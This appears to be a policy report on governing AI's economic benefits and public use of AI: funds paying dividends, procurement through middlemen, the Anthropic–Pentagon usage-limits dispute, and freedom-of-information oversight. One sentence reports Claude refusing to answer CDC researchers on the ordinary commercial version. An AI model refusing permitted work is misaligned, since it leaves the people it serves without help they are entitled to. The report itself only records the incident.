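According to *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026), the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it and was unlikely to become law. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders can introduce it again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he agreed the public should have equity but that he could not support 50%.

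### What each person would get

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right: 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and the United States has about 340 million people. The same 5% payout on the smaller proposals gives much less:

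| What the fund holds | Value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at its March valuation of $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI, at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $3.5 billion | $10 |
| 5% of six large AI companies | $800 billion | $40 billion | $118 |
| 50% of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |

The second row uses the valuation OpenAI was seeking in its latest funding round, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*. The third uses Hill and Menke's estimate for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*.

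None of these sums would replace a lost salary. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so even Sanders's $350 billion would cover only about 3% of the national wage bill. Limiting the payments to people who had lost work to AI would make each one much larger, but somebody would then have to decide whether AI or something else, such as poor management, had caused each job loss.

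Paying out 5% a year is also a problem because a fund can pay cash only if its companies pay dividends or it sells shares, and fast-growing AI companies tend to spend their money on chips. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies kept making no profit, he replied that the public could not lose money because it would not be buying the shares. The public would indeed have no purchase price to lose, but a fund with no dividends would have to sell 5% of its shares every year to make the promised payments. If it began with half of every company and the companies issued no new stock, it would hold about 30% after ten years, leaving the commission with fewer of the votes that Sanders wants it to use.

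A government could also use up the fund, and Hill and Menke describe Altman's plan as a trust of this kind. They calculate that selling a tenth of the original shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if share prices rose 10% a year. That averages about $410 per American per year, and payments would stop when the decade ended. Under the same assumption, paying out 5% of the fund each year would start at about $120 per person and leave more than $1.2 trillion in the fund after ten years. Using up the fund makes sense if people need help mainly during a rough transition, but a lasting fund is better suited to a permanent loss of wages.

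### How Alaska protects its fund

Most of these proposals cite the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. The fund has invested the state's oil money since 1976. It is worth about $91 billion and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*.

Alaska's constitution makes the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund hard to spend. It requires the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and similar income in the fund, and allows the principal to be used only for investments that produce income. Changing these rules would take a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature and the approval of a majority of voters. A state-owned corporation manages the investments, and the governor appoints all six of its trustees. Inflation can still reduce the principal's real value unless legislators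 add to it from earnings, which they have not done every year.

The earnings have far less protection, because they sit in a reserve that legislators can spend by a simple majority. State law contains a formula for the dividend, but in 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it. Residents got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The court held that the dividend needs an appropriation every year, like other spending, and that the governor can veto it.

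In 2018 Alaska's legislators passed a law that limits yearly withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value over earlier years. They did not set how much of this must go to residents, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for money in each budget. The dividend was more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. If the state paid 5% of the fund's $91 billion to its roughly 740,000 residents, each would get about $6,100. The 2026 dividend is about a fifth of that.

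Alaskans may have good reasons to prefer schools to cheques, but their history suggests that ordinary law is a weak basis for promising a fixed payment. Sanders's bill would be an ordinary law, which a later Congress could amend by the usual vote. It would also send the payout to the Treasury for direct payments "and other measures", so the payments could compete with other spending, as they have in Alaska. Constitutional protection like Alaska's is out of reach in practice, because three-quarters of the states must agree to amend the US Constitution.

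The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who owns the assets | Who votes the shares | Who sets the payout | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The company, until it pays | Its existing shareholders | A formula in the contract | The parties to the contract |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | The foundation | Its board | Its board, within charity law |
| Anthropic's fund | A subsidiary of Anthropic | Probably nobody | Anthropic | Anthropic |
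| Reported 5% stake | A federal fund or account holders | Undecided | Undecided | Probably Congress |
| Sanders's bill | A Treasury trust fund | Seven commissioners | The Act, at 5% a year | Congress |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | The state | A state corporation | Legislators and the governor, under a cap | Legislators, plus voters for the principal |

### When the regulator owns shares

When the 5% offer became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A government with OpenAI shares would have a financial interest in that decision, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out. The foundation has a similar conflict, since each is supposed to restrain a company and would lose money if doing so lowered the share price.

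The effect of a public stake on regulation depends partly on its size. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with 5% of the company would lose about $4 billion, a small sum in a federal budget. If tighter rules cut the value of the whole industry by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and every American's cheque would shrink by about $100. Voters would notice that, and they might join the companies in pressing the regulator to loosen the rules.

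Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, make this objection from the left. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator.) They argue that public ownership would give the government a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. They cite Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but has not steered them towards environmental policies. They would rather tax the energy that data centres use and have public institutions build AI models to compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that is far behind the best commercial models but much more transparent.

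Norway is an awkward example for Sanders and Schneier, though, because they recommend taxes. The Norwegian government earns its oil money mainly through heavy taxes on oil companies and through fields and shares that the state owns directly. The savings fund invests the proceeds abroad. If Norway is reluctant to close its oil fields, taxes are much of the reason.

The US government already has a financial interest in AI profits, since the federal corporate tax takes 21% of them. A 5% shareholding would add only about four percentage points to that. More importantly, a tax applies to every profitable company, while a shareholding in some companies gives officials a reason to favour those companies over their rivals. Share prices also react within minutes to a decision about a model, whereas tax receipts respond slowly and to many things at once.

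The government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel shows what favouritism could look like. After the government bought the stake in August 2025, Lutnick phoned the heads of other technology companies and urged them to consider Intel for their chips, according to a New York Times story that Sebastian Mallaby recounts in a podcast (Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*). Intel's shares had risen almost 400% by July 2026. How much the calls helped is unclear, because chip stocks were booming and the government wanted a strong American chipmaker whether or not it owned part of one. Mallaby suspects Altman hopes for similar treatment.

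The United States also has no administrator ready to manage such conflicts. By July, the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and a development finance agency had announced 30 such investments worth about $27 billion. No single law authorised the portfolio, and nobody was in charge of all of it. The government now has stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. During the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, Congress authorised the bailouts, and the government sold its shares in the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors within about five years. Democrats, who will control Congress in 2027, are likely to investigate the current stakes.

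A fund can reduce the conflict by holding non-voting shares, by using managers who have no contact with regulators, or by owning the whole stock market instead of a few AI companies. Hill and Menke favour the last option. They propose that the government borrow $200 billion a month for ten years, invest it in index funds, and then repay the $24 trillion of debt, which they expect would leave it about $21 trillion. That figure looks too optimistic. With the returns they assume (10% on shares, 4.5% interest on the debt), the investments would grow to about $40 trillion and the debt with interest to about $30 trillion, so the government would keep about $10 trillion. If shares did badly over the decade, it could owe more than the investments were worth.

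With index funds, the public would also give up the influence over AI companies that Sanders wants. But his commissioners would have to use the same votes to promote both public safety and financial solvency, which would give them a conflict of interest whenever the two goals clashed. A public body can avoid this conflict by restraining AI companies through regulation and leaving the shares to managers who only have to earn a return.

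### Sharing between countries

All the national plans would pay Americans. If the $350 billion a year in Sanders's plan were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year, which would be useful in rural Malawi though trivial in Vermont. But there is no world government to tax OpenAI, so sharing between countries depends on companies and rich governments agreeing to it.

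The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things countries can share: the resources for building AI (such as chips and data), access to finished AI systems, and the money that AI earns. A government may share these to support growth in poorer countries, help them become less dependent on foreign technology, or win allies for its approach to AI governance.

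What is shared affects who stays in control. A company that offers a free chatbot to a country's schools can withdraw it the following year. Chips give the recipient more independence but are also easier to misuse, so the supplier may insist on conditions. Money is the most flexible of the three and the easiest for a corrupt ministry to divert.

*Voice and Access in AI* (2024), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, distinguishes between access and voice. Access is the ability to use and build AI, and voice is a say in how others develop and govern it. Donors can easily provide access without voice. A fund whose board consists of AI companies and rich countries could deliver a lot of computing time to Kenya without giving Kenyans any power to object to the terms.

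In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund, with a broader membership, to help countries that lack computing power, data and skills. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions. That is less than 2% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets and under 50 cents for each person in the developing world. It could pay for training and some shared computers, but it would not make up for lost incomes.

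### Two schemes already in operation

International bodies have tried to collect money from companies before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's member states adopted in 2011.

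Under this framework, companies that make flu vaccines, drugs or tests and use WHO's laboratory network pay an annual contribution. Larger companies pay more, and together they owe $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when governments negotiated the deal. They have paid well over $250 million since 2012. WHO spends most of the money on laboratories and outbreak monitoring in poorer countries and keeps some in reserve for a pandemic. A vaccine maker that wants the network's virus samples must also sign a contract with WHO, in which it can promise, for example, to donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic.

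The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025 under the UN's biodiversity treaty, seeks much more money but has much less power to collect it. Drug, cosmetics, seed and biotechnology companies use genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes in online databases. Large companies that benefit from these sequences should pay the fund 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, and at least half of the money is meant to support indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund's backers hoped for as much as $1 billion a year. The first contribution, in 2025, was $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI.

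Both schemes have an accountable international body in charge and a published formula for what companies should pay. The main difference is that flu vaccine makers need WHO's network for the latest viruses from around the world, while anyone can download a genetic sequence without paying the Cali Fund. The flu scheme also deals with a few dozen companies that know their competitors are paying. The Cali Fund appeals to thousands of companies in many industries, and the first to pay the full amount would put itself at a disadvantage.

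The flu scheme also has weaknesses. Its contracts cover physical samples, so a company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence has less need to sign one. The pandemic promises are hard to enforce when every government wants vaccine for its own citizens first. And the scheme raises only $28 million a year, so it would take more than a century to raise the $3 billion that Guterres wants for AI.

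The UN's AI fund would be more like the Cali Fund, since a company could ignore it and lose nothing. In AI, the companies and the countries that host them control most of the chips and the best models, so poorer countries have nothing like Indonesia's virus samples to withhold. But they do have customers, public contracts, and in some cases minerals or cheap electricity. A large group of countries could agree to buy AI services only from companies that contribute, giving companies a commercial reason to pay. The countries would have to keep to that agreement even when a supplier offered one of them a private discount.

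## What changes when a government buys AI through a private middleman?

Governments also buy AI tools for benefits offices, hospitals and military headquarters. They do this through procurement, the process of choosing, contracting with and supervising suppliers. The money is public, but a reseller or consortium manager may do much of the work, and the agency may never deal with the company that trained the model.

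### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a city wants software that helps its staff decide claims for housing support. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, divide such a purchase into six stages. Leaving the contract makes a seventh:

1. Need: the city decides which decisions the software may influence and where a person must stay in charge.
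2. Tender: it writes its requirements and invites bids.
3. Award: it compares the bids, ideally after watching each product handle realistic claims, and picks a supplier.
4. Contract: the two sides agree on prices, records and how the supplier may update the model.
5. Acceptance test: caseworkers try the product before the city accepts it.
6. Monitoring: the city checks how the software behaves in daily use.
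7. Exit: the city renews, switches to another supplier or stops.

Abbasi and colleagues want buyers to turn principles into testable requirements. "Human oversight" is too vague to test. The city could instead require that a caseworker can override every recommendation, and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision. A tester could check both requirements in an afternoon. Abbasi and colleagues based the scheme on a review of earlier research and have not yet tried it on a real purchase.

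An acceptance test is less reassuring for AI than for a bridge or a fleet of buses, because the supplier can replace the underlying model a month later. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions. Under this proposal, an update that in effect changed the rule the agency applies to people would require a new legal process. No such duty exists yet, so a careful buyer would write a right to approve updates into the contract and repeat the acceptance test after each major update.

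### Four ways to buy

A government can build a tool with its own staff, contract directly with a developer, order through a reseller or a central purchasing deal, or use a consortium manager.

| Route | Who finds the supplier | Who can answer questions about the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Nobody needs to, except for any model the agency builds on | The agency's staff, for the parts they built | Needs skilled staff for years |
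| Direct contract | The agency | The developer | A small agency has little bargaining power |
| Reseller or central deal | A central office or the reseller | The developer, who may have no contract with the agency | Standard terms may not suit the job |
| Consortium manager | The manager, from among its members | The member doing the work | A fee, and records that may hide who did the work |

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the lists of AI uses that US agencies publish. Where the lists included development details, contractors had helped build 72% of the tools in full use, and agencies had built the other 28% on their own. Among tools not yet in use, the split was roughly even. Agencies may be getting better at building tools, so they build more of the newer ones themselves. Or they may be able to make a prototype but not turn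 it into something thousands of people can rely on. Most of the 3,600 entries had no information about who developed the tool, so the true shares could be quite different.

Governments that build AI tools in-house usually still depend on a private supplier. A city's programmers can build a housing tool in a few weeks on top of a commercial model, but the model's developer can still retire it or raise its price. The city can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, although its programmers then have to maintain it.

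A reseller is useful when an agency wants a standard product quickly. It already has a government contract, handles the invoices and can offer several companies' products. But it can't promise the agency more than the developer has promised the reseller. If the developer doesn't let resellers' customers inspect its test results, the agency won't see them, even if the reseller agrees that it should.

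### AI for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for the whole US government, arranged several nearly free AI offers in 2025. In August OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also charged $1, and its offer included Congress and the courts. Google charged 47 cents per agency through 2026, and in September xAI offered a price of 42 cents for 18 months.

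A central deal like this saves hundreds of offices from running their own tenders, and GSA can bargain harder than any one of them. The companies presumably hoped agencies would still be customers when the price went up. GSA and the companies publicised the opening prices, but not what agencies would pay afterwards.

A free year of an AI product generally saves an agency money only if switching to another product afterwards would cost less than a year's normal fee. Suppose an agency could buy a rival product for $3 million a year under a four-year contract, or $12 million in total. Instead it takes a free year, after which retraining staff and rebuilding its tools for another product would cost $2 million. The first supplier can then charge up to $11 million for the next three years, which is the rival's $9 million plus the $2 million cost of switching, and the agency still saves $1 million.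 If switching would cost $5 million, the supplier can charge up to $14 million, which is $2 million more than the agency would have paid the rival over four years.

Agencies could keep that cost down by trying several of the cheap products at once and not building anything important on just one of them. GSA could also have asked for a cap on renewal prices while the companies were still competing to be included.

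The introductory prices end at different times. OpenAI's was due to end in August 2026, Google's lasts until the end of December, and xAI's runs into March 2027. Anthropic's deal broke down for a reason unrelated to price. In February 2026, six months after the company and GSA announced the deal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. An agency that had planned only for a higher bill would have been unprepared to stop using them.

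### Consortium managers

US agencies normally buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook on competition, costs and contract terms. Congress also allows the defence department to sign "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from that rulebook, so officials and suppliers can negotiate terms from scratch. The department can pay for a prototype this way if the project meets one of four conditions, such as including a firm that does not usually work for the military. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can order production without another competition.

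The department often signs these agreements with a consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that work on one kind of technology. A consortium manager, usually a nonprofit, recruits members, researches the market and sends members the government's requests for proposals. Officials normally still choose the winners. The manager then passes the money on to the winners, and the government pays the manager for its services.

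The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has traced this spending as far as it can. According to its report *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the Defense Department committed $62.9 billion through other transaction agreements in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Prototypes accounted for $56.3 billion, and about half of that went through consortia. Federal records list one consortium manager, Advanced Technology International (ATI), as the recipient of $15.5 billion, five times as much as the arms maker Lockheed Martin, although ATI passed most of it on. A few managers have dominated for years. From 2019 to 2021, ATI handled $19 billion of the $24 billion that went through consortia, according to Acquisition Talk's *Consortia based OTAs larger but slower growing than stand alone OTA* (2022).

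Less is known about the fees. The DoD Inspector General (2021), the department's internal watchdog, found that officials had no guidance on what to pay a manager. Fees were often a percentage, according to Washington Technology's *Spending through OTAs lack of guidance, data, IG finds* (2021). A year later, GAO found that officials negotiating fees still had to rely on their own methods or ask around, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD still has work to do on OTA transparency per GAO* (2022). The 2021–24 records show four managers receiving a total of $24.5 billion, so each percentage point would be worth about $245 million. A manager paid a percentage has no financial reason to point out that a cheaper product would do the job.

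The inspector general found that department officials also relied on managers for security, both to vet members and to make sure that restricted information was safe.

The missing data make it hard to judge whether any of this works. GAO found that 395 of 2,431 records from 2023 and 2024 named the manager as the firm doing the work. This happens because the federal database copies the manager's name into the new entry when officials add a project by amending an existing agreement, and they cannot change it. The officials have the real names in their own files, but a member of Congress who searches the database will not find them.

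Results are even harder to trace. The department reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes in 2023, but GAO found that only seven had been correctly identified. The department therefore can't tell how often these prototypes turn into equipment that soldiers use. It also doesn't know how much money reaches the newcomers that the agreements are supposed to attract. About 94% of the spending went to agreements in which such firms had a significant role, but that role may be a small part of the project. The legal definition of a newcomer is also broad enough to include Microsoft.

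Supporters say that consortia speed up buying, encourage companies to work together and bring in new suppliers. George Mason University researchers who made this case counted 42 consortia in May 2022, four of which served agencies outside the defence department. Membership figures support the claim about new suppliers. In four consortia that GAO examined, firms new to defence work made up 80–85% of the members and led 50–60% of the projects.

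Speed is a weaker argument for middlemen. Space Force officials told GAO that using an other transaction cut two or three months from a selection that would normally take five, but they credited the flexible procedures, which an agency can use without a middleman. In 2024 the department committed more to prototypes outside consortia ($9.1 billion) than through them ($7.0 billion). A middleman adds a list of willing suppliers and some administrative help, which may be worth a modest fee to an office new to a technology.

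These agreements are becoming more important for AI because in March 2025 the defence secretary made them the default way to buy software. The department has been more cautious about weapons. In GAO's sample of 18 weapon programmes, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production, partly because those contracts let officials see the supplier's costs.

### What suppliers disclose

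A government needs to know what it is buying, whichever route it takes. American cities and states have tried to find this out together through the GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 member organisations. Its FactSheet contains 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about how their system works, what data they trained it on and how well it performs. Suppliers must complete it to join the coalition, which publishes a searchable collection of the answers.

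For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed FactSheets and spent about 20 hours interviewing 19 suppliers and officials. Two reviewers used an outside group's published scale to score each FactSheet from 1 (little or nothing relevant) to 3 (substantive).

Officials mostly wanted evidence that a system was safe and suitable for their city. They asked where the training data came from, whether the system might treat some groups unfairly, and whether the supplier would keep training it on the city's data. One finance specialist, however, didn't care about the technology and only wanted to know whether the product would solve the problem.

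Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for this. Twenty-two got the lowest mark for describing their training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Another supplier had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Twenty-one suppliers reported no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. Cities could not check the figures that other suppliers gave, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", because no supplier had used a public set of test questions.

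Part of the explanation is that the forms serve as advertisements. The coalition publishes them, so a small company may see the FactSheet as its first chance to impress a customer, and the coalition checks whether a form is complete but not whether it is true. But Kuehnert and colleagues also found reasons that would affect an honest supplier. Public-records laws let anyone, including a company's competitors, request documents it has sent to a government, and several suppliers feared giving away the methods that made their product better. Others had built their product on a model such as GPT-4 and could not answer because they did not know what data its developer had used.

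Longer forms would do little to fix these problems. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and then relying on trials, independent audits and the experience of other cities that have bought the same product. One official described a supplier that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. The suppliers studied had chosen to take part in a coalition about responsible AI, and the researchers worked closely with that coalition, so the average supplier may disclose even less.

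A mandatory form might get fuller answers, but a reseller can't provide information it doesn't have. To get that information, the buyer needs a contract that binds the developer.

### Audits and leaving

A buyer is locked in when leaving would cost more than a better product is worth. The cost builds up gradually as staff learn one system, programmers connect it to others, security officials approve it, and years of records accumulate in its format. Secrecy makes this worse because a buyer that can't see how a product works will struggle to specify a replacement.

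A public body that buys AI from a private supplier can have little control over it. Colleges, for example, often buy software that predicts which students will drop out, so that advisers can help them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that contracts for such systems generally forbid the college to inspect or change the model. If the predictions seem unfair, the college can only adjust the scores that the model produces. The researchers tested six ways of doing this with 168,550 records from a public college in Ontario, using their own model but treating it as if a supplier controlled it. The adjustments moved errors from some groups of students to others without consistently reducing them, and two of the methods favoured groups that were already doing well. With access to the model, a college could at least look for the source of the problem.

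An audit clause gives the buyer, or somebody it appoints, a right to inspect. To be useful, it must specify who may inspect what, how often and at whose expense. The auditor can promise confidentiality and report only conclusions, which addresses most of the objection about trade secrets. A city could learn that a system rejects too many disabled applicants without learning how the supplier built it. When the government buys through a middleman, the middleman's contract with the developer must include the same right, or the auditor will be able to inspect only the middleman.

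When a buyer leaves a supplier, a portability clause requires the supplier to hand over the buyer's data, logs and settings in a form that other products can read, and to help with the move for a fixed time at a fixed price. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use such terms to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. However, an AI tool is only partly portable, because instructions that work well with one model may fail with another. A sensible buyer therefore also keeps its own test cases, which it can run on any replacement.

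A government that owns the machines can still depend on its supplier. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, battlefield analysis software from the American company Palantir. The defence minister said Poland would keep all the servers and data. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this doesn't settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year.

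Switching AI suppliers can be hard, as the US military has found. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes the Washington Post as reporting that the military was still using Anthropic's model Claude to support bombing in Iran a month after the president's order to drop it. The Pentagon had given itself up to six months to switch.

### Should the supplier or the law limit how a government uses AI?

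The order followed a dispute about contract terms. The defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had used Claude largely through the platforms of other companies, which had accepted a usage policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that these limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

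In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, he declared it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, and said military contractors could not do business with it.

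The department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The majority accepted that the law in the California case required a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have, but held that the law before it required only a reasonable fear that the product might fail. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

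The courts also disagreed about an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court saw it as a reason to worry, while Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because the full court has reversed similar rulings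 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither court had to decide who ought to set the limits. The democratic case for leaving this to public law is that voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know before an operation that the software will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that they can't be sure of this if a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Anyone who accepts private terms that forbid surveillance will also find it hard to object when another company's terms forbid something the public wants.

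Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but said that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets, which a developer is well placed to know. Its argument about surveillance was more political. It said that AI allows the government to do things that lawmakers did not foresee, so "lawful" permits too much. A company may also decline to sell. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that suppliers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

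Anthropic's two limits should be handled differently. A warning that a product is unfit for some job belongs in a contract, as it would for a crane or a drug, and a buyer that ignores it should have to explain why. Legislators should decide whether the government may use AI to watch its own citizens. Until they do, a supplier's refusal is only slightly better than no limit. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the department could get the same capability elsewhere. A law would bind the department whichever company it bought from, and citizens could read it, whereas Anthropic's limits were in agreements between private companies.

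## Who can inspect, challenge and overrule the administrator?

When an administrator turns down a good proposal or favours a friend, outsiders need a way to find out and to get the decision changed. Americans have six main tools for this. Some work well against a public agency but barely at all against a private body that spends federal money or a charity, such as a private foundation, that spends private money.

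| Tool | Public agency | Private body spending federal money | Charity spending private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Yes, with exemptions | Mostly limited to records the agency has obtained | No |
| Public audit | Yes | Yes, for the federal money | No |
| Appeal | Within the agency, if its rules allow | To the agency, if its rules allow | Only if the charity offers one |
| Court review | Yes, for unlawful or arbitrary decisions | Mainly of the agency's part in the decision | Mainly contract claims and suits by a state attorney general |
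| Legislative hearing | Yes, and legislators control the budget | Yes, and legislators can end the funding | Yes, but there is no public budget to cut |
| Removal of leaders | By the president or the agency's head | By its own board, unless the agency appoints the board | By its own board, or by a court |

### Requests for information

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. It doesn't cover private organisations, even those that depend on federal grants. The main case on their records is the Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980).

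Between 1961 and 1978, a federal health institute gave about $15 million to a group of doctors comparing diabetes treatments at 12 clinics. The group reported that one common drug increased the risk of dying from heart disease. Other doctors doubted this finding and asked for the raw data, more than 55 million records on over 1,000 patients. When the group refused, the critics asked the federal health department for the data.

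The government had the right to inspect the group's records and even to take permanent custody of them, but it had left them with the group. The court ruled, seven to two, that they were not "agency records", because an agency must create or obtain a record before the public can demand it. The government's funding, supervision and unused right of access did not change this. Federal drug regulators had copied a small sample of the data for an audit, and the critics could get that sample.

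Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that secret government is just as harmful when private organisations do agencies' work. He would have asked how much a record mattered to understanding a government decision and how closely the agency was tied to the record. The majority's rule is easier to apply, but it gives an agency that wants to avoid embarrassment a reason not to collect its grantees' files.

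Congress softened the rule in 1998. The public can now request data from federally funded research if the researchers have published their findings and an agency has relied on them in an action with the force of law. This would help someone challenging a drug label more than a scientist trying to learn why a nonprofit rejected a proposal. If NSF paid a nonprofit to choose AI safety projects and the reviewers' scores stayed on the nonprofit's computers, the scientist probably couldn't get them. NSF could fix much of this by requiring the nonprofit to send it the scores and reasons for every decision, although exemptions for privacy and trade secrets would still apply.

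### Public bodies can also keep secrets

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds risky research, including a £59 million programme on AI safety. It had a starting budget of £800 million, but the 2022 law that created it exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that answering requests would slow down a small agency. The National Audit Office still audits ARIA's accounts, and the public can ask the science department for any information it holds about ARIA.

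The Act covers British universities, so a journalist could send a request to a university that won an ARIA grant but not to ARIA itself. Here the recipients are more open than the funder, the reverse of *Forsham*. The Alignment Project is also easier to question than ARIA, because the institute that runs it belongs to a government department.

A body subject to information law can still withhold almost everything. In the summer of 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the White House described the framework only in general terms and did not say which companies were involved or what legal authority it relied on. Allen works for Protect Democracy, a watchdog group that requested the documents on 7 August and sued two White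 House offices and two departments on 1 September. The group called the reviews a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

The first release came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse, the names of the government's "trusted partners", and the legal basis. On 30 October officials withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They withheld the framework under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and privileged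 internal documents.

The government has a good case for hiding some of this. A description of how officials test whether a model can help build a weapon could help somebody build one. The case for hiding the legal basis of the reviews, or the names of all the partners, is weaker. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But the Act requires an agency to justify withholding any record, classified or not.

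The lawsuit still forced officials to search for the records, list them with dates and give a legal reason for withholding each one. A judge can also read the documents in private and order their release. If a private body had run the reviews on its own authority, Protect Democracy would have had nobody to sue for the records.

Information rights also depend on staff to answer requests. In April 2025 a watchdog sued the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for closing the office that handled them. In 2026 a judge let the main claim go ahead without deciding who was right, according to Law&Crime's *Trump-appointed judge allows lawsuit challenging FOIA office closure to move forward*.

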